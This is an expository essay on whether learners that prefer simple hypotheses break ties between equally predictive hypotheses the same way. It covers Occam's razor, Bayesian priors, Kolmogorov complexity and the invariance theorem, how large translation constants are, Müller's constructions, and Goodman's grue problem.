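# Simplicity as a tie-breaker: whether learners that favour simple hypotheses choose the same one

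## Hypotheses that predict equally well, and the case for agreement through simplicity

More than one hypothesis can fit the same evidence equally well. For example, the rule "double the position" produces the ten numbers 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20. So does the rule "double the position *n*, then add the product (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)…(*n* − 10)", because at each of the first ten positions one of the brackets is zero, which makes the whole product zero. At position eleven the product is 10 × 9 × … × 1, or 3,628,800, so the doubling rule gives 22 and the longer rule gives 3,628,822.

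Almost everyone expects 22, usually because the doubling rule is simpler. The preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits is called Occam's razor, after the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham. If very different kinds of learners (people, scientific communities, statistical methods, neural networks) all share this preference, it might lead them to the same hypotheses, and so to the same inventory of things in the world, though this is less obvious than it seems.

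### Provisional ties and exact ties

Hypotheses are tied when they give the evidence considered the same probability. A tie is provisional if some possible observation would break it. The doubling rule and its longer rival are provisionally tied, because the eleventh number would separate them. A tie is exact if the hypotheses agree on every possible observation. The doubling rule ties exactly with the rule "start at 2 and keep adding 2", even though doubling calculates each number from its position in the sequence and adding calculates it from the previous number.

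One might reply that these are two ways of writing a single rule, but that reply is less convincing for an example from physics. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets out an argument by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who treated these two possibilities as rival theories that no evidence could ever decide between. The theories seem to disagree about the world, since they differ on whether the universe is moving.

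Philosophers of science call provisional ties transient underdetermination and exact ties permanent underdetermination. Provisional ties are everywhere. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. Philosophers disagree about how common exact ties are. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that a judgment that no possible observation could break a tie is only as reliable as the instruments and background theories of the day. For example, Henri Poincaré observed in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) that physicists usually began a calculation by assuming either that matter is continuous or that it consists of atoms, and that the results were the same either way. He called such assumptions "indifferent". Within a decade, Jean Perrin's measurements of particles jittering in water had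 persuaded most physicists that atoms exist, which showed that the tie was provisional even though it had looked exact in most calculations.

Laudan and Leplin added that two theories with identical consequences may still differ in support, for instance when a broader, well-confirmed theory implies only one of them. That is right, but the two theories are not tied in the sense used here if the evidence considered includes the evidence for the broader theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the usual reply to Laudan and Leplin is similar, comparing whole systems of belief instead of single theories.

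A learner's ontology is the set of objects, quantities and categories it uses to represent the world. In a provisional tie, the choice of hypothesis affects both the ontology and the predictions. In an exact tie, the hypotheses make the same predictions, so learners can disagree only about ontology.

### Why the prior decides

A learner's prior is the probability it gives a hypothesis before seeing the data. Bayes' rule turns priors into posteriors, the probabilities after the data. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

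$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

Write this out for two hypotheses and divide one line by the other. The term $P(E)$ appears in both and cancels:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses assigned to the observations. For tied hypotheses this ratio is 1 by definition, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Any preference the learner has between the two therefore existed before the first observation.

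The same result holds when a learner updates after each observation. In the version of the rule given in *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the latest outcome, then rescales all the weights. Tied hypotheses that assign equal probabilities at each step get equal multipliers, so the ratio between their weights does not change. If the tie is exact, the ratio never changes. In the number example, it stays the same until position eleven, where observing 22 reduces the longer rule's weight to zero, however large it was.

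A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some hypotheses over others that fit its data equally well. The term is broader than "prior", since not every learner has an explicit list of priors. Sterkenburg considers it a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning algorithm has such biases, and that they lead to success in some circumstances and failure in others.

A simplicity prior gives simpler hypotheses more probability, by some stated measure of simplicity. A common version makes the probability of a hypothesis proportional to $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length of its description in bits (binary digits). The best-known choice of $L$ is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a given machine. Suppose the doubling rule takes 40 bits to describe and its longer rival 50. The prior odds are then

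$$\frac{2^{-40}}{2^{-50}} = 2^{10} = 1{,}024 \text{ to } 1.$$

If the learner considers only those two hypotheses, it gives the doubling rule a probability of about 99.9%. The odds depend only on the difference in length, so lengths of 1,040 and 1,050 bits would give the same odds. A difference of one bit gives odds of 2 to 1, and a difference of twenty gives more than a million to one. Quite small differences therefore come close to settling a tie, which is a large part of the appeal of simplicity as a tie-breaker. But a second learner, whose language makes the rival 10 bits shorter, will favour the rival with the same 99.9% confidence after seeing the same ten numbers.

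### The argument from simplicity to a shared ontology

Spelled out, the reasoning that leads from a taste for simplicity to a common picture of the world has four premises:

1. Capable learners favour simpler hypotheses.
2. They measure simplicity in nearly the same way.
3. The preference is strong enough to single out one of the tied hypotheses.
4. Learners that choose the same hypothesis represent the world in the same terms.

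If all four hold, capable learners with the same evidence will share an ontology, even when competing hypotheses make exactly the same predictions and no experiment could decide between them.

"Nearly" in the second premise and "strong enough" in the third depend on each other. Suppose one learner finds the doubling rule 10 bits shorter than its rival, and a second learner's length for each rule differs from the first's by at most 3 bits. In the worst case, the gap shrinks by 3 bits for each rule, to 4 bits, and the second learner still prefers the doubling rule by at least 16 to 1. If the lengths can differ by 5 bits for each rule, the gap may vanish. Agreement is guaranteed only when the gap between the rivals is more than twice the most that the learners' lengths for any one rule can differ.

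The preference for simplicity can also fall short when the simplest hypothesis has many rivals, even if it outweighs each of them by 1,024 to 1. If there are 1,024 rivals, each 10 bits longer, their combined weight equals that of the simplest hypothesis, which then has a probability of one half. A learner that adopts the hypothesis with the most weight will still choose the simplest one, but a strict Bayesian learner averages over every hypothesis it considers possible and so does not settle on any.

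How much the last premise must establish depends on what counts as the same hypothesis. If hypotheses with identical predictions count as one, learners can choose the same hypothesis and still disagree about what exists. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes two such learners, the imaginary agents Alice and Bob, who agree on the probability of every observation under study but may explain those observations by different hidden variables. The paper traces the difficulty to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who famously argued that models with the same testable predictions can have radically different internal structures. If the universe at rest and the universe in motion instead count as two hypotheses, as they do in the definition of an exact tie, then choosing the same hypothesis already involves a good deal of agreement about what exists. The last premise then has less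 to establish, and the argument depends more on the claim that simplicity can pick one of the two.

### Who has reasoned this way

Few people have stated all four premises together. Poincaré comes close to stating the first. He wrote in *Science and Hypothesis* that any fact can be generalised in infinitely many ways, and that only simplicity can guide the choice among them. He added that even physicists who doubt that natural laws are simple have to act as if they were, or give up generalising. One of his examples goes beyond tie-breaking. Three ways of calculating the mass of Jupiter gave close but different results. A gravitational constant that varied between the three cases would have fitted the data much better, but physicists rejected it as needlessly complicated.

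Poincaré did not, however, conclude from shared simplicity that theories describe the same objects. Theorists of dispersion (the way a material bends different colours of light by different amounts) had reached the same equations from what he called seemingly distant starting points. He thought the truth in their theories was the relation they had in common, between things that some called by one name and others by another. In one sense these theorists agreed on a hypothesis, but their agreement left open what kinds of things exist.

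Quine also used simplicity to choose between rival adjustments to a body of belief, but alongside familiarity, scope, fruitfulness and a reluctance to disturb existing beliefs. He attributed the preference to human psychology. Familiarity and reluctance depend on a learner's history, so two learners could both follow Quine's principles and choose different adjustments. Philosophers still debate the standing of such criteria. *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (Tulodziecki, 2025) defends an account of what these criteria can settle in actual scientific cases.

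In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, explicitly extended the argument to minds in general. He argued that people could converse with aliens because any evolving intelligence will meet certain ideas that are far simpler than anything else with similar uses. Part of his evidence came from an experiment in which he and his student Daniel Bobrow listed the smallest Turing machines (Alan Turing's minimal model of a computer) and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most fell into loops. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one. Minsky saw this as the beginning of arithmetic and inferred that a mind searching through simple processes would find counting long before any alternative. He called his arguments very weak.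 He worked out only the case of arithmetic and suspected that the idea extended to objects, causes and goals. His search also used a single format for writing machines, so "simple" meant simple in that format.

The best-known recent version is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that many kinds of mind settle on the same concepts. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth divided it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away from it. To predict a gearbox, for example, one needs the rotation angle of each gear but can ignore the motions of its atoms. The second claim is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and the third is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn approximately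 the same ones. This differs slightly from the argument from simplicity, because the agreement comes mainly from the physical world, where noise and chaos wipe out most detail over distance. Compactness matters because a learner far smaller than its surroundings has to discard most of the detail.

The hypothesis allows learners to differ, and its defenders have tried to say how much. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) separate the claim that learners draw on a common stock of abstractions from the claim that this stock is roughly discrete. They again use the example of a gear. One system might track its speed and its temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. If all weightings were equally good, the possible concepts would form a continuum. In the comments under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader proposed separating a "useful"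 from a "unique" abstraction hypothesis and accepted only the former, citing rival schools within a single science. Another doubted that a concept such as justice depends mostly on the thing it describes rather than on human instincts and history. Wentworth replied to the second reader that an island people near the equator may well have no concept of snow, but that two minds that do have one will not have concepts of it that are different yet arbitrarily close.

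In a later post, *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, Wentworth and David Lorell base the case for agreement mainly on simplicity. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised learner that weighs hypotheses by the length of the programs that express them. In the story, the customer and the bartender are both such learners, and the customer points at an unfamiliar drink and gets the one they expected. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if both learners look for the shortest descriptions with a certain structure, and the drinks have that structure, the learners will sort the drinks into approximately the same kinds. They explicitly assume that both learners use the same Turing machine, and therefore the same measure of simplicity.

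### Agreeing and being right

Learners that share a simplicity prior can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the ten even numbers came from the longer rule. Two such learners would both wrongly predict 22, with the same confidence, because their shared bias favours the shorter rule whether or not it is true.

Poincaré discussed a similar real case. Under Mariotte's law (Boyle's law in English-speaking countries), the pressure of a gas varies inversely with its volume at a fixed temperature. Physicists once treated the law's simplicity as an argument for its accuracy. According to the kinetic theory, however, the gas molecules move along very irregular paths, and the simple law appears only in the average. Poincaré called this kind of simplicity apparent, but he thought that even apparent simplicity must have a cause and so gives good reason to expect the law to hold in similar cases.

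Current writers on shared concepts disagree over this distinction. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers a deliberately weaker alternative to Wentworth's conjecture. It proposes that similar environments and a common need to compress data push learners towards similar concepts, much as sharks and dolphins evolved the same body shape from very different ancestors. The convergence may then reflect the pressures on the learners as much as any structure in the world, and a change of architecture or training could undo it. *An Ontology of Representations* raises a related objection to the idea that neural networks are approaching a single correct representation of reality. It argues that this idea assumes a bias towards simplicity is "truth tracking".

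Learners can also make true predictions without agreeing on a hypothesis. Two physicists who disagree about whether Newton's universe is at rest can both make only true predictions, even though at most one of them is right about the universe, if there is a fact of the matter.

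## Program length depends on the machine that runs the program

The argument from simplicity to a shared ontology requires learners to measure simplicity in nearly the same way. Kolmogorov complexity replaces each learner's taste with a number, but that number is the length of a program, so it depends on the programming language. The usual defence is a theorem that limits how much the choice of language can change the number. The theorem is correct, but the limit is too loose to guarantee that learners will agree about short hypotheses.

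### Universal machines and the invariance theorem

A machine, in this context, is anything that reads a string of bits (the program) and then either outputs another string or never stops. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ on a machine $U$ is

$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\},$$

where $|p|$ is the number of bits in the program $p$. A thousand zeros have low complexity on any ordinary machine, because a short loop prints them. The results of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to 1,000, because usually the only way to produce them is to list them.

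Some machines make poor yardsticks. A machine that can output only zeros, for instance, has no program at all for most strings. The reference machine therefore has to be universal, meaning that it can imitate every other machine. Ray Solomonoff gave a precise definition in 1964, which Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, compare with later ones. A machine $U$ is universal if, for every machine $V$, there is a fixed string $v$ such that

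$$U(vp) = V(p) \quad \text{for every program } p.$$

The string $v$ is an interpreter. When $v$ precedes any program written for $V$, $U$ does what $V would have done. Solomonoff called $v$ the "translation instructions", and its length is the translation constant. Having such a string requires more of $U$ than the ability to carry out any computation. *Turing-Complete vs Turing-Universal* explains that the lambda calculus (a notation for computation built entirely from functions) can express every computation but has no built-in way to switch to behaving like another machine from some point on.

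The invariance theorem follows almost at once. If $U$ is universal and its interpreter for $V$ is $a$ bits long, then for every string $x$

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + a.$$

To prove it, let $p$ be the shortest program that makes $V$ output $x$, so $p$ is $K_V(x)$ bits long. Putting the interpreter $v$ in front of $p$ gives the program $vp$, which is $a + K_V(x)$ bits long. Since $U(vp) = V(p) = x$, the shortest program for $x$ on $U$ cannot be longer than $vp$.

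If $V$ is universal too, the same argument works in reverse, with an interpreter of $b$ bits. Neither constant depends on the string $x$.

Kolmogorov used a slightly weaker requirement than Solomonoff. He asked only that no other machine beat the reference machine by more than a constant, however the reference machine achieves this. Bauwens and colleagues prove that, for the definition above, the two requirements allow exactly the same complexity functions, so what follows holds under either one.

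### What the theorem guarantees about a tie

Kolmogorov complexity applies to strings, so comparing hypotheses requires choosing a string to represent each one. In a provisional tie, each hypothesis can be represented by its predictions, because the predictions differ somewhere. In an exact tie, the predictions are identical, so they have the same complexity on any given machine. For example, "double the position" and "start at 2 and keep adding 2" generate the same sequence. To break an exact tie, a learner has to measure the length of the program that writes out the hypothesis itself, including the objects and quantities it mentions. The theorem covers both cases.

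Suppose that $U$ needs $a$ bits to run $V$'s programs, that $V$ needs $b$ bits to run $U$'s, and that on $U$ hypothesis $A$ is $g$ bits shorter than hypothesis $B$. Moving from $U$ to $V$ can lengthen $A$ by at most $b$ bits and shorten $B$ by at most $a$ bits:

$$K_V(A) \le K_U(A) + b, \qquad K_V(B) \ge K_U(B) - a.$$

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

$$K_V(B) - K_V(A) \ge g - (a + b).$$

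If $g$ is greater than $a + b$, then $A$ must also be shorter on $V$. Otherwise the theorem does not determine the order on $V$, which may be the same as on $U$, a tie or the reverse. This sharpens the earlier rule that the gap must be more than twice the largest possible difference in length. Translation can add little length in one direction and a lot in the other, and only the total matters.

A reversal might look like this:

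| Machine | Length of $A$ | Length of $B$ | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ | 100 bits | 115 bits | 32,768 to 1 for $A$ |
| $V$ | 120 bits | 102 bits | 262,144 to 1 for $B$ |

On $U$, the program for hypothesis $A$ is 15 bits shorter than the program for hypothesis $B$, so a learner using $U$ favours $A$ by a factor of $2^{15}$, or 32,768. On $V$, the program for $B$ is 18 bits shorter, so a learner using $V$ favours $B$ by a factor of $2^{18}$, or 262,144. If these are the only two hypotheses, the first learner gives $A$ a probability of about 99.997%, and the second gives $B$ about 99.9996%. Both have correctly followed the rule "prefer the shorter program".

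The invariance theorem allows this if the constants are large enough. $A$ is 20 bits longer on $V$ than on $U$, so $b$ must be at least 20. $B$ is 13 bits longer on $U$ than on $V$, so $a$ must be at least 13. Therefore $a + b$ must be at least 33, which is also the sum of the two gaps, 15 and 18. In general, two machines can favour opposite hypotheses by $g$ and $h$ bits only if $g + h$ is at most $a + b$. Thirty-three bits is about four characters of ordinary text, and interpreters between different languages are usually much longer.

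Very small gaps in complexity may reflect only how a machine encodes its programs. Bauwens and colleagues point out that some universal machines give every string an even complexity, and others give every string an odd one. On either kind of machine, two hypotheses never differ by exactly one bit, so a learner using one would never assign them prior odds of 2 to 1.

### A universal machine with a favourite string

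The definition of a universal machine allows someone to build a preference into it. Müller gives an extreme example in *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible*. The example starts with an ordinary universal machine, $U_{\text{nice}}$, and a string $s$ produced by tossing a coin a million times. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than a million bits makes $U_{\text{nice}}$ output $s$.

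A second machine, $U_{\text{bad}}$, outputs $s$ if its program is the single bit 0. If its program begins with 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest on $U_{\text{nice}}$. It gives no output for any other program. $U_{\text{bad}}$ is universal because it can run any $U_{\text{nice}}$ program with a 1 added in front, and $U_{\text{nice}}$ can imitate every other machine.

Müller compares the machines by their algorithmic probabilities. The algorithmic probability of a string is the chance that a machine fed random bits outputs it, a close relative of the Solomonoff prior. Random bits spell out a particular program of length $L$ with probability $2^{-L}$, so

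$$P_U(s) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) = s} 2^{-|p|}.$$

(For these sums to make sense as probabilities, the machines may accept only programs that do not begin with another complete program.) On $U_{\text{nice}}$ the probability of $s$ is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. On $U_{\text{bad}}$ the first random bit is 0 half of the time, and the machine then outputs $s$ immediately. In the other half of cases $U_{\text{nice}}$ takes over and has its usual minuscule chance of producing $s$. Hence

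$$P_{U_{\text{bad}}}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} P_{U_{\text{nice}}}(s) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A string that was practically impossible on one universal machine is more probable on the other than all other strings put together.

The invariance theorem still holds. $U_{\text{bad}}$ needs one extra bit to run $U_{\text{nice}}$'s programs, and $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs about a million extra bits to run $U_{\text{bad}}$'s, because its interpreter for $U_{\text{bad}}$ has to contain $s$. The constants are finite for any given pair of machines, but Müller could as easily have tossed the coin a billion times, so no single constant covers all pairs.

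The same construction can settle any tie either way. If the program 0 outputs the doubling rule's longer rival, the rival now has a length of one bit and every other rule has a length of at least two, so the learner prefers 3,628,822 to 22 as the eleventh number. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend Solomonoff's approach but accept that, for any short sequence and any finite continuation of it, one can choose a universal machine that predicts that continuation.

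On $U_{\text{bad}}$, however, every string other than $s$ has only programs that begin with 1, so its complexity is exactly one bit greater than on $U_{\text{nice}}$. The difference in complexity between any two hypotheses that do not involve $s$ is therefore the same on both machines, even though the translation constants add up to more than a million bits. That total, $a + b$, describes the worst case, and the difference may change by far less in most comparisons. A machine also cannot make everything simple, because there are only $2^k - 1$ strings of fewer than $k$ bits, so at most that many objects can have programs shorter than $k$ bits.

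Müller agrees that $U_{\text{bad}}$ seems unnatural, but he proves that one appealing way of ruling out such machines fails. Milder versions of its design look quite sensible. Bauwens and colleagues describe a machine that reduces the constants in certain proofs. Different 10-bit prefixes call up different useful functions, perhaps a hundred of them, and one more prefix runs the original machine. No string becomes more than 10 bits more complex, and anything that depends on the chosen functions can become much simpler. A programming language with a standard library works in much the same way, and arguably so does a science with a technical vocabulary.

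Suppose one of those functions takes 60 bits to program from scratch. On the new machine, a hypothesis that uses it needs 10 bits to call the function and up to 10 more to supply its input, so it can become about 40 bits shorter. A rival that doesn't use the library becomes about 10 bits longer. The difference between their lengths therefore changes by about 50 bits, enough to overturn odds of more than a trillion to one. Two learners with different libraries could easily break a tie differently, even if neither machine is especially strange.

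### How large the constants are

In 1965, Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a reference machine in a non-arbitrary way, but he expected program lengths on reasonable machines to differ by "hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands of bits". He concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes.

Leonid Levin replied in 1977 that Kolmogorov had not said how to choose a machine that would keep the constants this small. Levin also wanted smaller constants. Complexity often appears as an exponent, and he argued that an acceptable constant is then tens of bits. Ideally, the choice among natural measures would make a difference of only a few bits, but that would require a very explicit idea of what "natural" means. He proposed his own construction and thought it would probably differ from other natural methods by no more than a few hundred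 bits, or several tens of bits in one version. Both men's figures were estimates, and according to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody seems to have used Levin's machine since.

John Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes a version of the lambda calculus designed to make Kolmogorov complexity concrete. Its universal machine reads the code of a function and then passes that function the rest of the input. This fixes how programs and their input are read, which the plain lambda calculus leaves open. The whole machine is a program of 232 bits.

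That figure shows how compact the language is, but a translation constant requires an interpreter for a different language. Tromp wrote one for Brainfuck, a toy language with eight instructions. *Lambda Calculus in 383 Bytes* (Justine, 2022) goes in the opposite direction, with an interpreter for binary lambda calculus written in the machine code of ordinary PC processors. *LambdaLisp* is a large interpreter for a fairly full version of Lisp, with strings, 32-bit integers and object-oriented programming. The table gives the lengths of these interpreters and of a pair for combinatory logic, a close relative of the lambda calculus that has no variables.

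| Language to run | Language of the interpreter | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic | Binary lambda calculus | 130 |
| Binary lambda calculus | Combinatory logic | 617 |
| Brainfuck | Binary lambda calculus (byte version) | 829 |
| Binary lambda calculus | PC machine code | 3,064 |
| Lisp | Binary lambda calculus | 163,654 |

Only combinatory logic and binary lambda calculus have entries in both directions, and for them $a + b$ is 747 bits. The theorem guarantees that these two languages rank a pair of hypotheses in the same order only if the gap in one language exceeds 747 bits, which corresponds to odds of roughly $10^{225}$ to 1. The table gives only one of the two terms for Brainfuck, because Tromp leaves the reverse interpreter as an exercise.

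All these lengths are upper bounds, since someone might find a shorter interpreter. Shorter programs have already lowered the constants in related theorems. One standard inequality compares the complexity of a pair of objects with the complexity of the first plus that of the second given the first's shortest program. Bauwens and colleagues report that Tromp proved it with a constant of 1,876 bits, and Tromp's own page lists 657 bits. No general method can find the minimum, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string.

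Bauwens and colleagues make a much less optimistic estimate for languages people actually program in. Home computers of the 8-bit era had about 32 kilobytes of memory, and an interpreter or compiler for a language such as Pascal could sometimes fit into several kilobytes, each about 8,000 bits. From this they infer constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, though they call it only a rough analogy. *LambdaLisp* is somewhat above that range.

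Kolmogorov's "hundreds of bits" therefore seems about right for languages that logicians designed to be tiny, and too low for most others. Those other languages may be the better guide to learners in general, because nobody designed the human brain to have a short interpreter. Nobody has measured the translation constant between a brain and anything else.

Even the small constants are large compared with simple hypotheses. Tromp gives a 167-bit program that generates the sequence marking which numbers are prime. The lengths of two hypotheses cannot differ by more than the length of the longer one, so if both take fewer than 747 bits, the theorem cannot guarantee that even binary lambda calculus and combinatory logic rank them in the same order. The doubling rule and its rival are probably both shorter than that.

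Newton's universe is a similar case. The hypothesis that the universe moves at a particular velocity has to include that velocity, which takes about 30 bits if each of the three components has ten binary digits. The hypothesis that the universe is at rest saves those 30 bits, which corresponds to odds of about a billion to one in its favour, but the saving is far less than $a + b$ for any pair of languages in the table. Specifying the velocity to hundreds of digits would usually make the gap large enough for the guarantee to apply, at least between the most compact languages.

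Sensible languages may well agree about many ties that the theorem leaves open. Tromp compares the 167-bit program for the primes with a well-known 23-character (184-bit) one in Haskell, a practical language. Their lengths differ by only 17 bits, although an interpreter for all of Haskell would be enormous. But the theorem gives no reason to expect languages to agree, so anyone who relies on such agreement has to check the particular hypotheses and languages involved.

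### Whether a few hundred bits is a small number

People who know this mathematics well have drawn opposite conclusions from it. In the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *brief break*, for example, Tim Tyler objected to a claim in AI researcher Shane Legg's thesis that complexity does not depend too much on the choice of universal machine.

Legg replied that the reference machine is usually very small, with few states and symbols, so there is little room to hide anything in it. Many simple Turing machines can simulate each other with a few hundred bits of input. Those few hundred bits would matter to a learner with only a few bytes of data, he said, but not to one using a few kilobytes or more to predict the stock market or the results of particle physics experiments.

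Tyler answered that the difference has no bound until someone restricts the choice of machines. He added that even a 100-bit difference would change the probability by a factor of $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$, which might well matter when comparing the small theories that science often uses. Legg replied that a factor of $2^{100}$ is small compared with any moderate amount of data.

Legg is right when the data favour one of the hypotheses. Suppose the choice of machine gives a false hypothesis a 300-bit advantage over the true one, and each observation is twice as probable under the true hypothesis. After 300 observations the two hypotheses are equally probable, and after 400 the true one is $2^{100}$ times as probable as the false one. Three hundred bits is less than 40 bytes, and most learners have far more data than that. This is why predictions based on different universal machines tend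 to converge.

Tyler is right about ties, and could have made the point more strongly. Data cannot change the odds between hypotheses that remain tied, so the factor of $2^{100}$ stays the same after a kilobyte of data or a billion kilobytes.

Kolmogorov's remark about *War and Peace* concerns how much information a single object contains. If the shortest program for the novel takes 5 million bits, a change of 500 bits alters its complexity by only 0.01%, which is negligible for that purpose. But choosing between two hypotheses depends only on the difference between their lengths. If two hypotheses of about 5 million bits each differ by 20 bits, a change of 500 bits in one of them can easily reverse their order.

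Levin's concern about exponents also applies beyond tie-breaking. Bauwens and colleagues discuss how to decide whether a sequence of 1,000 supposed coin tosses is too regular to be random. Every sequence has the same probability, $2^{-1000}$, so probability alone cannot explain why a thousand tails in a row would be suspicious. They answer that this sequence is simple as well as improbable. About $2^{K}$ outcomes have a complexity of $K$ or less, so they measure surprise by multiplying the probability by $2^{K}$. A sequence with a complexity of 980 bits scores $2^{980} \times 2^{-1000} = 2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, which most people would consider strong evidence against a fair coin. On a machine where the same sequence takes 20 more bits, the score is 1 and the evidence disappears. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of basing a standard for statistical proof in court on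 any particular complexity function.

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest reducing the dependence on the machine by placing everything the learner already knows, perhaps even all of scientific knowledge, before the new data, so that the learner never has to predict from a short sequence. This should help with prediction, but it breaks a tie between two hypotheses only if the background knowledge is more probable under one than under the other. In that case, they were tied only because the learner had left out some of its evidence.

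## Attempts to single out a natural reference machine

Hardly anyone would accept a universal machine with a million random bits built into it as a fair measure of simplicity. If a principled rule excluded such machines and admitted only one machine, or a small family of similar ones, learners who followed the rule would measure simplicity in nearly the same way.

Bauwens and colleagues remark that if everyone agreed on one programming language, "simpler" would have an objective, though somewhat arbitrary, meaning. Such a convention would be enough for mathematicians, but learners that have never been in contact cannot agree on one. To choose the same machine, each would need a reason it could discover alone.

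### Grue and the choice of primitives

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the difficulty in 1955, ten years before Kolmogorov published his definition. Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman introduced the word "grue" for things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. The examined emeralds are all grue as well as green, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are tied until the next emerald is examined.

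Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words a language treats as basic. In English, "green" just names a colour, while the definition of "grue" mentions observation. But suppose a community grows up with "grue" and "bleen", a word for things that are blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed. Its members would have to define "green" as "grue if already observed, otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem contrived to them.

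Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a learner that has seen ten zeros and has to predict the next bit. In Python, a two-line loop prints zeros for ever, while a program that prints ten zeros and then ones needs a counter and several more lines. A preference for shorter programs therefore seems to favour another zero. But on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter.

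Such a machine is easy to design. Let $U$ be an ordinary universal machine, and let $W$ run every program exactly as $U$ does but flip each bit of the output after the tenth. The program that makes $U$ print a hundred zeros makes $W$ print ten zeros and ninety ones, and the reverse is also true. If $\sigma$ stands for the flipping, then for every string $x$

$$K_W(x) = K_U(\sigma(x)).$$

The two strings therefore swap complexities. If the string of a hundred zeros is 10 bits simpler on $U$ than the string that switches to ones, it is 10 bits more complex on $W$, and a learner that uses $W$ prefers the switch by about 1,024 to 1. $W$ is universal and contains no hidden million-bit string. Flipping the later bits twice restores the original, so $U$ is also "$W$ with the later bits flipped", just as "green" can be defined from "grue" and "bleen".

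Most people would call $U$ the natural machine. If their reason is that $U$ makes the unbroken run of zeros simpler, they have used their own judgment of simplicity to choose the machine that was supposed to supply that judgment. Neth concludes that without an independent reason to prefer the natural machine, Solomonoff's method gives no reason to expect another zero. Goodman's own solution was that people should project "green" because they have used it in many successful predictions. That may be good advice, but learners with different histories could follow it and project different words.

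### Machines that emulate one another at random

Müller looked for an independent reason to prefer some reference machines in how easily machines emulate one another. His million-bit machine, $U_{\text{bad}}$, can emulate the ordinary machine $U_{\text{nice}}$ with a much shorter program than $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs to emulate $U_{\text{bad}}$. Perhaps unnatural machines are hard to emulate in general.

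After a machine $C$ reads a single bit, say 1, it treats the rest of its input, $y$, as some machine $D$ would, where $D(y) = C(1y)$. Each machine leads in this way to two others, one for each possible bit, and if $C$ is universal then at least one of the two is too. Müller's random walk follows these steps between universal machines, tossing a coin whenever both options are universal. From $U_{\text{bad}}$ it always goes straight to $U_{\text{nice}}$, because the other bit leads to a machine that is not universal. To return to $U_{\text{bad}}$, the walk must pick about a million particular bits in a row.

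A long walk might therefore spend almost all its time at machines that are easy to emulate. If the fraction of time spent at each machine $U$ settled down to a fixed value $\mu(U)$, whatever the starting point, those values would form what mathematicians call a stationary distribution. Müller could then have defined the probability of a string without choosing a machine:

$$P(s) = \sum_{U} \mu(U)\,P_U(s).$$

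But the fractions do not settle down in this way. Müller proves this with an endless chain of machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$ The machine $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into $M_{i+1}$. Every machine in the chain is universal, because the right number of zeros always leads out. The chance of getting out, however, is 1/2 at $M_1$, 1/4 at $M_2$, 1/8 at $M_3$ and so on. The chance of never getting out is

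$$\left(1 - \tfrac12\right)\left(1 - \tfrac14\right)\left(1 - \tfrac18\right)\cdots \approx 0.289.$$

A walk that reaches $M_1$ therefore has at least a 29% chance of continuing along the chain forever. Any universal machine can emulate $M_1$, so the walk can reach it from any machine. The walk eventually leaves every machine permanently, and the fraction of time it spends at each one tends to zero. Müller compares $M_1$ to a computer virus because each machine in the chain mostly emulates a slightly modified copy of itself.

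One could try to repair the method by banning such chains. Müller shows that the walk settles down on some restricted sets of machines, including some finite ones, but he knows of no interesting example. His second argument shows why finding one would not be enough.

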